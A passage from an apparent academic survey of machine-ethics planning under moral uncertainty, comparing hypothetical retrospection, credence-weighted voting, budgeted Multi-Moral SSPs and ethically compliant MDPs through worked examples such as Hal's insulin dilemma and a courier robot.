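Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, offer a different reason, which is that the procedure lets a machine justify its choice as well as make it. Their program handles single actions. One example, from a later book by Hansson, is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that may win a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses gets nothing but can still defend the decision, because the chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple, while someone who took the apple has no such defence.

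For each possible outcome, the program constructs an argument that it was acceptable to choose the action that led there. An argument for action $a_1$ with outcome $b_1$ attacks an argument for action $a_2$ with outcome $b_2$ if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

- Did $b_2$ violate a moral principle that $b_1$ did not?
- Was $a_2$ more likely than $a_1$ to violate that principle?

For utilitarianism, the two questions are whether $b_2$ has lower utility than $b_1$ and whether $a_2$ has lower expected utility than $a_1$. A yes to the first means there are grounds for complaint, and a yes to the second means the agent could have foreseen them. An action's acceptability is the total probability of its outcomes whose arguments are not attacked, and the program selects the action with the highest acceptability.

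In the main example, a university library's computer notices that every other student on a course has borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book to a student who is revising the night before a test. The recommendation raises her chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54 but uses the other students' data without their consent. If only her result matters, every outcome of recommending the book is free of attacks. Ignoring the book is indefensible if she fails, which has probability 0.7. A rule against misusing data adds an attack on every outcome of the recommendation. Its acceptability falls to 0, while that of ignoring the book is 0.3, so the program ignores the book. (The published pseudocode cancels two attacks that run in opposite directions between the same pair of outcomes. Under that rule, ignoring the book would score 1, although the choice would be the same.)

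The program can also rank classes of utility lexicographically. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the problem of small probabilities. If holidays are in a higher class than apples, the program ranks a remote chance of a holiday above a free apple every day.

### Scoring Hal's policies

The 2025 version constructs one argument for each history of each policy. Write $W_m(h)$ for the worth that theory $m$ assigns to history $h$, and $W_m(\pi)$ for the worth that it assigns to policy $\pi$ as a whole. On behalf of theory $m$, the argument for policy $\pi'$ from history $h'$ attacks the argument for $\pi$ from $h$ when

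$$W_m(h') \succ W_m(h) \quad\text{and}\quad W_m(\pi') \succ W_m(\pi).$$

These conditions correspond to the two critical questions. If a theory ranked above $m$ prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$, it blocks $m$'s attack. A theory of the same rank as $m$ cannot block the attack.

The remaining attacks determine a policy's non-acceptability, and Hal should choose a policy with the lowest score. Kolker and colleagues describe the score in words as the probability of reaching an outcome with negative retrospection "for each moral theory". On this reading, each theory counts once per history, however many arguments it supplies:

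$$N(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\, n(\pi,h),$$

where $n(\pi,h)$ is the number of theories with at least one unblocked attack on policy $\pi$ from history $h$.

Suppose utility and the ban have the same rank. If Hal waits twice, utility attacks the two histories in which he dies, whose total probability is 0.84. Taking the insulin now has the highest expected utility, so utility attacks none of its histories, but the ban attacks all four.

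If Hal waits and then takes the insulin, utility attacks every history except the one in which both neighbours live. That history has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the attacked histories have a total probability of 0.76. The ban attacks only the histories in which he lives long enough to steal, which have a total probability of 0.4.

| Policy | Attacks by utility | Attacks by the ban | Non-acceptability |
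|---|---|---|---|
| Wait twice | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Take now | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wait, then take | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.16 |

Hal should therefore wait twice, accepting an 84 per cent chance of death to avoid a theft. This is surprising for a method that is supposed to treat the two theories equally. It happens because each theory can add at most 1 to a policy's score. Taking the insulin now always breaks the ban, so the ban adds the full 1 to that policy's score. Even if waiting were certain to kill Hal, utility would add only 1 to the score for waiting, and the two policies would tie.

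The number of lives at stake doesn't affect the scores either. If a hundred people depended on Carla's insulin and lived or died together, with the same probabilities as Hal, all three scores would stay the same, because an attack depends on whether an outcome is worse, not how much worse.

If utility ranks first, it blocks the ban's attacks on the two policies that involve stealing, because both have higher expected utility than waiting twice. Taking now scores 0, waiting and then taking scores 0.76, and waiting twice scores 0.84. If the ban ranks first, it blocks utility's attacks on waiting twice, so waiting twice scores 0. Taking now still scores 1. Waiting and then taking still scores 1.16, because it ties with taking now under the ban, so utility's attack on it isn't blocked.

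With expected utility and an absolute ban, strictly ranking the theories always selects the lexicographic winner. A theory can attack the winner only in favor of a policy that is better under that theory. The winner must then be better under some higher-ranked theory, since otherwise the other policy would have won, and that higher-ranked theory blocks the attack. The winner therefore scores 0. Every policy that loses to it scores more than 0, because the attack from the highest-ranked theory that separates the two is not blocked. The arguments therefore affect the choice only when theories share a rank.

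With utilitarianism alone, the procedure therefore maximises expected utility, the rule that Hansson set out to replace. His procedure is more permissive because an option only has to be acceptable, not the best. He considers a doctor who can prescribe one drug with a 70 per cent chance of curing a patient or another with an 80 per cent chance. She should probably prescribe the second if these estimates are well founded, but he thinks she has more freedom to choose if they are shaky. In the formal version, however, any difference in expected worth is enough for an attack.

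The versions also treat unlikely outcomes differently. Hansson judges an option only by its least defensible outcome, whereas Kolker and colleagues add up the unacceptability of all its outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose we score each outcome by the number of theories under which it is unacceptable. The worst outcome scores 1 for waiting twice, 1 for taking now and 2 for waiting and then taking, because Hal may steal under that last policy and still fail to prevent a death. Hansson's rule would eliminate the last policy but leave the other two tied.

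### What counts as one attack

The published formula for non-acceptability does not match the description in words. It multiplies the probability of each history by the number of arguments that attack it. For instance, when Hal takes the insulin now, waiting twice supplies three arguments against him, one for each of its histories, so the ban adds 3 instead of 1. The caption to the published diagram of the insulin case suggests another count, in which the probability of a history counts once if anything attacks that history. This count is equivalent to the 2023 rule.

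The pseudocode adds a further complication, because it merges histories that have the same worth under every theory before it compares them. If utility and the ban have the same rank, the possible readings give these scores:

| What is counted | Wait twice | Take now | Wait, then take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each history once, if anything attacks it | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each theory once per history | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
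| Every attacking argument | 1.68 | 3.00 | 2.04 |
| Every attacking argument, after merging | 1.68 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Waiting twice ranks first under the first three counts, although the third reverses the order of the other two policies. Under the fourth, Hal should wait and then take the insulin. This is hard to accept, because taking the insulin now dominates waiting and then taking it. The planner in the 2025 paper would avoid this result by discarding Pareto-dominated policies before scoring the rest. Waiting twice would then rank first under all four counts.

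Counting every argument has a deeper flaw, because the number of histories depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. If the model also recorded whether it rained, each policy would have more histories and could supply more attacks, even though nothing morally important had changed. Counting each theory once per history avoids this, so the figures below use that count.

### Adding an option

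The scores can also depend on which alternatives are available. Suppose one theory cares about expected utility and another, of equal rank, about the expected number of thefts. Consider three plans:

| Plan | Utility | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or −10, equally likely | 0 |
| B | 0 for certain | 0.6 |
| C | +10 with probability 0.4, −10 with probability 0.6 | 0.5 |

The expected utilities of the three policies are −5, 0 and −2. If only A and B are available, A is attacked under utility for its bad outcome and scores 0.5, while B is attacked under the other theory for its thefts and scores 0.6. The agent should choose A, which has the lower score.

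Adding C raises A's score to 1. C has a higher expected utility than A and offers a chance of +10, so it can attack even A's good outcome on utility. It cannot attack B on utility, because its expected utility is lower than B's. It can attack B's thefts, but A has already done so for the same theory, so B still scores 0.6. C scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The agent should now choose B, even though A and B have not changed and the agent does not choose C.

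Discarding dominated plans would not help, because all three are undominated. Hansson might accept some dependence of this kind. Kolker and colleagues explain that he thinks assessments should be purely comparative, since choosing A always means choosing it instead of something else. But it is hard to see why the chance to choose C should be a reason to prefer B to A. This problem cannot arise when a strict ranking determines the lexicographic winner, because removing a losing policy does not change the winner.

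### Voting by credence

One can also treat moral uncertainty as a matter of degree. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and use a voting procedure over the theories to choose the agent's actions.

The obvious method is to weight each theory's values by its credence and add them up, but the result depends on the units used for each theory. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Utilitarianism assigns −5 to doing nothing and −1 to diverting the trolley, while a simple deontological theory assigns 0 and −1. With equal credences, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.5. Changing the deontological value of diverting to −10 would leave that theory's ranking of the options the same, but diverting would then score −5.5,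 which is worse than doing nothing.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its scale. They try two voting systems. One of them, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget for votes for or against actions and multiplies those votes by the theory's credence. Training leads to strategic voting, like that of players in a game.

In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, regardless of how many people were on the track, because each theory spent its whole voting budget on its preferred action even when it had little at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second in advance, the theories sometimes saved votes for later, so the stakes began to affect the outcome.

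Nash voting also fails to find compromises. In another version of the problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. With five people on the track, the values are:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both theories, but apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never selected it.

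Non-acceptability shares this weakness. If the theories have equal rank, one attacks pushing, one attacks doing nothing, and both attack diverting, so diverting, the compromise, has the worst score. When outcomes are certain, a policy's score is the number of theories that rank another policy above it. The procedure then amounts to plurality voting, in which the option that the most voters rank first wins. Counting every attacking argument would instead give the Borda count, which adds up each option's positions in the voters' rankings. All three options in this example would then tie at 2.

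The second system, variance voting, does not allow strategic votes. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total value that theory $i$ expects if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its joint policy, and let $\mu_i(s)$ be the average of this value over the available actions. With credences $C_i$, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

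Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the theory's values across actions, averaged over the states that the agent encounters. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the units. Because the variance is averaged over many states, a theory has more influence in states where its values vary more across actions than usual.

If we treat the example with the large man as a single decision and give each theory a credence of one half, variance voting gives diverting the trolley a score of 0.39 and each of the other two actions a score of −0.20. It therefore selects the compromise, diverting the trolley.

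Variance voting is vulnerable to irrelevant options. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem, with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory recommends this action, but it increases the variance of utilitarianism more than that of deontology, which weakens the utilitarian vote on the other actions. In a single decision with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent.

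Hal's case shows the same effect. Suppose the two theories vote once on his policies, with equal credence, and the ban assigns −1 to any policy that may lead to theft. Taking the insulin now scores 0.35, waiting twice scores 0.29, and waiting and then taking it scores −0.64, so Hal takes it at once. If waiting and then taking it is not an option, the other two policies tie.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains why such problems are hard to avoid. Suppose a voting system without randomness never chooses an option when every voter prefers another, and its choice between two options never depends on a third. Arrow proved that a single voter must then dictate the result. A strict ranking of theories meets both conditions, but only because the top theory is a dictator, which decides the choice whenever it ranks one option above another.

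An agent could avoid a fixed dictator by choosing a theory at random, in proportion to its credence in each. But if one theory favours shutting down the internet permanently, an agent that draws often enough will eventually shut it down, however small its credence in that theory. This gives Kolker and colleagues a further reason to exclude random policies.

Both approaches must also decide what counts as a separate theory. Suppose we replace Hal's utilitarianism with two variants that agree about his case, both ranked equal to the ban. The score for waiting twice rises from 0.84 to 1.68, while the score for taking now stays at 1, so taking now wins. If the theories have credences, we can divide the original credence between the variants. Ecoffet and Lehman found that this can still reverse a result if credence determines the size of a theory's budget, so they multiply the votes by the credences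 instead. Splitting a theory then makes no difference as long as the variants vote alike.

Voting on each step creates a problem that scoring whole policies avoids. In one experiment, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Utilitarianism votes strongly for the lie if its estimates assume that its preferred action will also win the next vote. If deontology then wins the vote on pushing, the agent has lied but doesn't push the man, which is worse than doing nothing by deontology's standard and no better by utilitarianism's. Ecoffet and Lehman largely prevent this by training each theory's estimates on the actions the agent actually takes.

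Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments give limited evidence about larger problems, because all of them used small grid worlds, with one training run for each variant, and Nash voting often failed to settle on a stable result. Variance voting was more stable, but they construct a case in which it can never settle, because each choice changes the variances so that the other choice wins.

Voting requires a credence for every theory and numerical values that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a theory that contains a strict priority must be converted in some way first. Non-acceptability requires only a ranking of the theories and a way to compare histories and policies under each theory, so it can include an absolute ban without conversion, but it does not represent degrees of confidence in the theories.

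Reliable credences may be hard to obtain. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how to combine moral evaluations from simulation-based studies while accounting for the context in which people made them. It proves that a broad class of methods violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined result to favour one option over another if all the separate evaluations do. It interprets this result as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data. One proposed remedy is to collect richer ethical information through structured dialogue and argumentation.

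## Adding a goal, costs and a budget

Hal had no task apart from surviving and doing right by Carla. Most automated systems have a job to do, and doing it morally often takes extra time, fuel or money. Kolker and colleagues add a job and its cost to their model in the Multi-Moral Stochastic Shortest Path Problem (Multi-Moral SSP). It keeps all eight items of the Multi-Moral MDP and adds three more:

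- $R$, the non-moral cost, a consideration in $C$ that adds up expected amounts as utility does but belongs to no moral theory;
- $b$, the budget, a positive number that limits the expected cost of a policy;
- $G$, a set of goal states, which the agent never leaves once it has reached one.

Every step outside a goal state must cost more than zero. This includes steps in states from which the agent can no longer reach a goal, such as the state in which Hal is dead. If those steps cost nothing, an agent could stay within its budget by getting stuck early.

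Let $c(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ from the initial state and $N(\pi)$ its non-acceptability, the score from hypothetical retrospection. The agent first discards every policy that costs more than the budget, then keeps the policies with the lowest non-acceptability, and finally takes the cheapest of those:

$$\Pi_b = \{\pi : c(\pi) \le b\}, \qquad \Pi_b^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_b} N(\pi), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_b^*} c(\pi).$$

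So cost matters twice, as a limit before any moral comparison and as a tie-breaker after it.

In an ordinary SSP, a proper policy reaches a goal with probability 1. This requirement is too strict when there is a horizon, because bad luck can keep the agent from its goal until time runs out. Kolker and colleagues instead call a policy proper if it has a nonzero chance of reaching a goal within the budget. They assume that every improper policy has an expected cost above $b$ and that at least one proper policy has an expected cost of at most $b$, so the budget alone rules out every improper policy.

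This is a weak sense of "proper". In the larger version of the Lost Insulin, there are twenty steps of ten minutes, each step costs 1, the goal is for Hal to have insulin, and the budget is 18.5. A policy that never gets him insulin costs 20 and is ruled out. But a policy that gets him insulin after five steps in one case out of ten, and never in the others, has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 and is allowed. Ensuring that a policy reaches the goal reliably takes a separate requirement.

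### Positive moral loops

Kolker and colleagues introduce the budget because of a problem they call a positive moral loop, a cycle that brings a moral gain each time an agent repeats it, so the agent never reaches its goal. Their example is a system that manages investments for a private business and should do so ethically. If giving to charity is always morally better than not giving, the best policy by moral standards alone is to donate until the business is bankrupt.

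Suppose a courier robot is at its depot. Making its delivery takes one step and costs 4. Before it leaves, it can do good deeds, each of which takes one step, costs 2 and brings it back to the depot. The horizon is eight steps, the budget is 10, and the only moral theory counts good deeds. With $k$ good deeds the trip costs $2k + 4$, so the budget allows three. Three deeds followed by the delivery has a non-acceptability of 0, because every other policy that makes the delivery within the budget does less good.

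No stationary policy can produce this behaviour. The depot is the same state before and after each good deed, so a stationary policy either does the deed every time or never does it. A robot that does the deed every time never delivers anything and spends 16 over the eight steps, which exceeds the budget. The robot must therefore go straight to its customer, leaving 6 of the budget unspent. A policy that depends on time can prescribe good deeds in the first three steps and the delivery in the fourth. This is why Kolker and colleagues use time-dependent policies, although solutions to SSPs are usually stationary.

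The robot example also shows why improper policies must cost more than the budget. If the horizon were five steps, the robot could do five good deeds at a total cost of exactly 10, which is within its budget. This policy would do more good than any other, so it would be the best one even though the robot would never deliver anything. Whoever sets up the problem has to choose a horizon $H$ long enough to prevent this. It is sufficient that $H$ times the minimum step cost exceeds $b$.

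However, the time is only a rough substitute for a count of good deeds. It works here because the robot does one good deed in every step until it leaves. If people asked for help at random moments, the time would not determine how many people the robot had helped, so the state would have to include the count. Kolker and colleagues suggest that future planners might instead remove the loops, as some existing planners do with other traps.

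### What the budget overrides

The agent discards policies that exceed the budget before it compares the rest morally, so the budget has strict priority over the whole ranking $L$. Suppose the robot can reach its customer by crossing a private garden, at a cost of 4, or by taking the public road, at a cost of 12, and an absolute ban on trespassing ranks first. With a budget of 10, the robot crosses the garden despite the ban. It would do so even with a budget of 11.99, when the road is only 0.01 over budget.

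The published experiment includes a similar case, in which Carla's welfare and an absolute ban on stealing have equal rank. Hal could obey the ban by waiting for his delivery, but that would cost 20, and the budget is 18.5. Every policy within the budget involves some chance of theft, including the one the agent chooses. Kolker and colleagues nevertheless report a non-acceptability of 0, which normally means there is nothing to fault.

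The score is 0 because the planner discards policies that are over budget before it constructs any arguments, so no argument against the theft can be based on the lawful policy. Someone reviewing the decision from the score alone would not learn that Hal had broken a ban to stay within budget. Scoring the chosen policy a second time, against all policies, would help. For example, the robot's walk through the garden scores 0 among the policies within budget and 1 among all policies, and the difference is due entirely to the budget.

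What could justify giving cost this much authority? Kolker and colleagues interpret $b$ as the cost that an agent "is willing to spend on morality" before it reaches its goal. Taken literally this is not quite right, since $b$ also has to cover the job itself. The robot has a budget of 10 but only 6 to spend on good deeds. If roadworks raise the cost of the delivery from 4 to 7, it can afford one good deed instead of three, although nobody has decided to care less about morality. It would be closer to the stated meaning to set

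$$b = c_{\min} + m,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest way to do the job and $m$ is the allowance for morality.

The moral justification for the budget $b$ depends on what kind of limit it is. If $b$ is everything the agent has, such as the charge in a battery, it needs little defence, since nobody can be obliged to use what does not exist. But such a limit ought to hold in every history, not just on average. $b$ may instead be the most the owner is willing to spend. Kolker and colleagues defend this kind of limit on practical grounds, arguing that stakeholders will not adopt a system that fails to achieve its goals.

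This supports having some limit, but not the same limit on every duty. Most people think the duty to help others ends at some level of sacrifice, and that a business need not ruin itself by giving to charity. Far fewer would excuse a business that stole its supplies because buying them was over budget. A single number $b$ sets the same limit on both duties.

A designer can remove forbidden actions from $A$, so that the budget limits only the remaining duties. There may then be no way to reach the goal within the budget, contrary to the model's assumption, and the owner would have to raise the budget or give up the job. Alternatively, the designer could add a theory that limits total cost to 10, ranked below the ban on stealing and above charity. As with other thresholds, the state would then have to record the total cost so far.

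### Average and actual spending

Hal could incur a cost of 100 in some histories on a budget of 40, because the budget limited only his expected cost. To see how much this matters, suppose each of the robot's good deeds costs either 1 or 5, with equal probability, and the robot learns the cost only after doing the deed. The delivery still costs 4 and the budget is still 10.

A good deed now costs 3 on average, so the robot can plan two of them at an expected cost of 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. But in one case out of four, both deeds cost 5 and it spends 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. If no history may cost more than 10, a robot that knows only the time has to stop after one good deed, since a second might take it to 14. A robot that also remembers what it has spent can do a second good deed if the first cost 1, because the total will be at most 1 + 5 + 4 = 10.

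| The limit of 10 applies to | Policy | Average good deeds | Highest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Two good deeds | 2 | 14 |
| Every history, spending not recorded | One good deed | 1 | 9 |
| Every history, spending recorded | A second only if the first cost 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the stricter kind of limit, under which the cost so far may never exceed the budget in any history. It shows that a policy that is optimal under a limit on expected cost can violate the stricter limit by any amount. Lowering the limit on expected cost until no history overspends can give a policy that is arbitrarily far from optimal. Policies that ignore how much the agent has spent can also be arbitrarily far from optimal, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

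A limit on the average is reasonable for a courier firm with thousands of deliveries, because the expensive trips and the cheap ones roughly average out. It is less reasonable for Hal, who faces his choice once. It also does not fully solve the problem of the charitable business, which could keep to its budget on average and still go bankrupt in a bad year.

The same distinction applies when the limit is on harm. In an experiment in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), a navigation algorithm minimised the cost of its route while keeping the risk of contact in a picking zone below a limit. As the limit fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average contact rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the cost of the route rose from 22.41 to 33.99. The algorithm met the limit only as an average over time, so the risk may have exceeded it in some periods.

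### Choosing at random

A limit on expected cost can also make it worthwhile to act at random, as Hal's allowance of thefts did. Suppose that a good policy costs 8, a bad one costs 2 and the budget is 5. An agent that must settle on one of them can afford only the bad one. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected cost is

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

so it can afford to do the right thing half the time. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that in finite-horizon problems with such a limit, there may be no optimal policy without randomness.

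*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) gives an example with two limits. A commuter wants to get to work as quickly as possible, with an expected price of at most 15 and an expected effort of at most 10. She can run, take a taxi, or walk to the station for a train that is cancelled half the time. The only optimal policy is to run with probability one half and otherwise take a taxi, which meets both limits exactly. Running breaks one limit and taking a taxi breaks the other, so she exceeds a limit every day and meets both only on average.

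Kolker and colleagues exclude random policies partly for simplicity and partly on moral grounds. The exclusion simplifies their definitions because two policies can be mixed in infinitely many ways, and if each mixture counted as a further policy, each could supply arguments against the others. But excluding random policies doesn't make the best policy easier to find in general. According to *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), efficient methods exist for finding the best random policy under a limit on expected cost, but finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The paper does provide an efficient way to find nearly optimal policies.

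Those efficient methods need numerical rewards, so they would not apply directly to a model that allows absolute bans. The moral reason for avoiding random policies is therefore more important, and it has some merit. An agent can often excuse a bad outcome by saying that it could not have foreseen it. It cannot use that excuse if it tossed a coin and then did wrong, because it could have chosen the right action instead of leaving the choice to chance. There are also practical reasons to avoid random policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) avoids random policies in aircraft operations because deterministic ones are easier to explain and more reliable.

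But randomness is not always morally objectionable. If an ambulance can reach only one of two equally needy patients, a coin toss gives each of them a chance. The Multi-Moral SSP would break the tie by cost, so the patient who lives further away would always lose. Excluding randomness also doesn't protect the person whom the bad policy would wrong. Allowing the agent to toss a coin would reduce her risk of being wronged from certainty to one half.

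An agent can also avoid the exclusion. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the state records the weather. A policy that behaves well when it rains and badly when it does not is not random in the model's sense, has an expected cost of 5 and is permissible. But the weather is no better a reason for doing wrong than a coin toss. Whether an agent may split its conduct this way would then depend on which irrelevant facts the modeller happened to include.

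How much an agent gains from randomness depends on the moral theory and the problem. If a bad policy breaks an absolute ban, tossing a coin between it and another policy gains nothing, because any chance of a violation is as bad as certainty. The mixture and the bad policy tie, and the agent takes the bad policy because it has the lower cost. In *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), the loss from excluding random policies was negligible in most instances but greater in problems where an agent has to cross a grid. In the navigation experiment in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, no single route had a contact rate near 0.15, so the best policy without randomness took a much longer and safer route at a cost of 29.35, compared with 25.49 for the algorithm's mixture of routes.

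If the limit applies to every history, mixing policies no longer has an advantage. Each policy in the mixture would have to stay within the limit on its own, so the agent could follow the best of them. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for limits on the resources an agent must have available, rather than those it expects to use. Under those limits, randomness can only increase the resources a policy needs. Someone who finds random moral choices unacceptable therefore has a reason to prefer a limit on every history, since a limit on the average makes random choices attractive.

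### Maximising the task within moral limits

One can also reverse the arrangement and maximise performance on the task within limits set by morality. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call a system of this kind an ethically compliant autonomous system. It has three parts: a decision model for the task, such as an MDP; an ethical context, which contains the morally relevant information; and a moral principle $\rho$, which classifies every policy as moral or immoral. The system solves

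$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi).$$

They keep morality separate from the reward because combining them has unpredictable effects on behaviour and requires an exchange rate between things that may have none.

To find the best policy, they use a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its variables are occupancy measures. For each state and action, $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted by a factor $\gamma$. If $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the program is

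$$\max_\mu \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0,$$

together with the moral principle, written as a constraint on $\mu$. Here $R$ is the task reward, not the cost of the Multi-Moral SSP. (The published objective omits $P(s,a,s')$, which it needs because the reward depends on the next state.) The equation says that visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Once the program is solved, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state.

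Svegliato and colleagues give simplified versions of three ethical theories, the same three that Stojanovski and colleagues later expressed through values:

- Under divine command theory, $P(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0$ for every forbidden state $f$, so the agent never risks entering one.
- Under prima facie duties, each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total may not exceed a tolerance $\tau$.
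- Under virtue ethics, the agent may take an action in a state only if a morally exemplary person has done so in one of a set of recorded examples.

The tolerance in the second version is a budget for wrongdoing, and it has the same two effects as a cost budget. A single history can exceed it, and an agent may need to act randomly to use all of it. In one simulation, a car with a tolerance for neglected duties chooses at random whether to drive at high speed on its first road when there are few pedestrians. Always taking the more frequent action would remove the randomness, but it can exceed the tolerance. For example, if the tolerance allows the car to speed 60 per cent of the time, a car that always speeds exceeds it.

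Positive moral loops do not arise in these systems because a policy only has to satisfy the moral principle. If the principle required one good deed, the courier robot would do one and then make its delivery, since a second would add cost without making the policy more moral. A solution to the Multi-Moral SSP must instead be the best policy by the standards of its moral theories. The problem needs a budget because, without one, the robot may always be able to improve its policy by doing another good deed.

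The two approaches differ most when acting morally has a high cost or is impossible. An ethically compliant robot takes the public road whatever the cost, and if no policy satisfies the moral principle, its problem has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and say that its developers should reconsider its moral implications. They also suggest that when stakeholders disagree, one might require a policy to satisfy all their principles. In Hal's original two-hour problem, no policy could do so if one principle forbade theft and another limited his risk of dying to 30 per cent. Kolker and colleagues consider it an advantage that their algorithm finds a proper policy whenever one exists. But an owner who gets no policy learns that the job and the moral requirements are incompatible, which is not apparent when a planner returns a theft with a score of 0.

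An ethically compliant system has no limit on what morality may cost, but one can measure the cost afterwards. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as

$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty,$$

the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best moral policy and that of the best policy without moral limits. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, explain that one could use the mean, the median or the sum instead, but that an average might hide a few states where the price is very high. The budget in the Multi-Moral SSP concerns only the initial state.

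Svegliato and colleagues tested their approach on a driving task with three trips through a town. The task is like the one on which Stojanovski and colleagues later measured the price of morality. Pedestrian traffic on each road is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car can drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage.

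| Ethical theory | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No high speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
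| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second and sixth rows are identical because, in this town, forbidding speeds that are too high for the traffic leads to the same driving as copying someone who never uses them. The price therefore depends on the behaviour a theory rules out rather than its name. It can also vary greatly between trips. Avoiding highways and crowded places adds little to the price of the third trip but more than quadruples that of the second, so a designer who chose a budget based on the third trip might set it too low to meet the same moral requirement on the second.

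(The last row does not fit the published definition of virtue ethics. Since an action is permissible if it appears in any example, adding examples should make the rule looser and the price no higher. The car must instead have had to satisfy both kinds of example at once.)

Svegliato and colleagues also ran a user study with seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics. Each had to make a self-driving car meet the same requirements twice, once by changing its reward function and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties. On average, the car could drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once, and it could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Using the ethical context, all seven produced an optimal policy with exactly one expected violation. When they changed the reward function, most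 produced a car that was too aggressive or slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the ethical context and 45 with the reward function.

The study had only seven participants, and its task favoured the ethical context. A requirement of "at most once on average" has the same form as the tolerance for prima facie duties, so the experts only had to enter the right penalties. A reward function suits this requirement poorly, because every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, and such a policy may not be able to use the allowance exactly. The study gives some evidence that developers make fewer mistakes when they can state a moral limit directly, but it did not test requirements that conflict or that are more naturally expressed as a ranking.

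## A search algorithm for ranked moral theories under a budget

Hal's two-hour problem has three policies, few enough to compare by hand. A problem with two actions and a hundred combinations of state and time has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, which is more than 10³⁰. Kolker and colleagues therefore wrote MPlan, a planner that works in two stages. It first searches for the policies that fit the budget and that no other policy dominates. It then scores these by non-acceptability and returns the one with the lowest score, breaking ties by lowest cost.

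The search adapts a method from *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2023), which addresses shortest path problems with several objectives. Kolker and colleagues say they made three changes. Worth no longer has to be a number, because each moral consideration has its own rules for combining and comparing values. MPlan limits only the non-moral cost, while the earlier method sets an upper limit on every objective. MPlan also adds a final comparison by arguments, which Kolker and colleagues first used for single actions.

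### How the search proceeds

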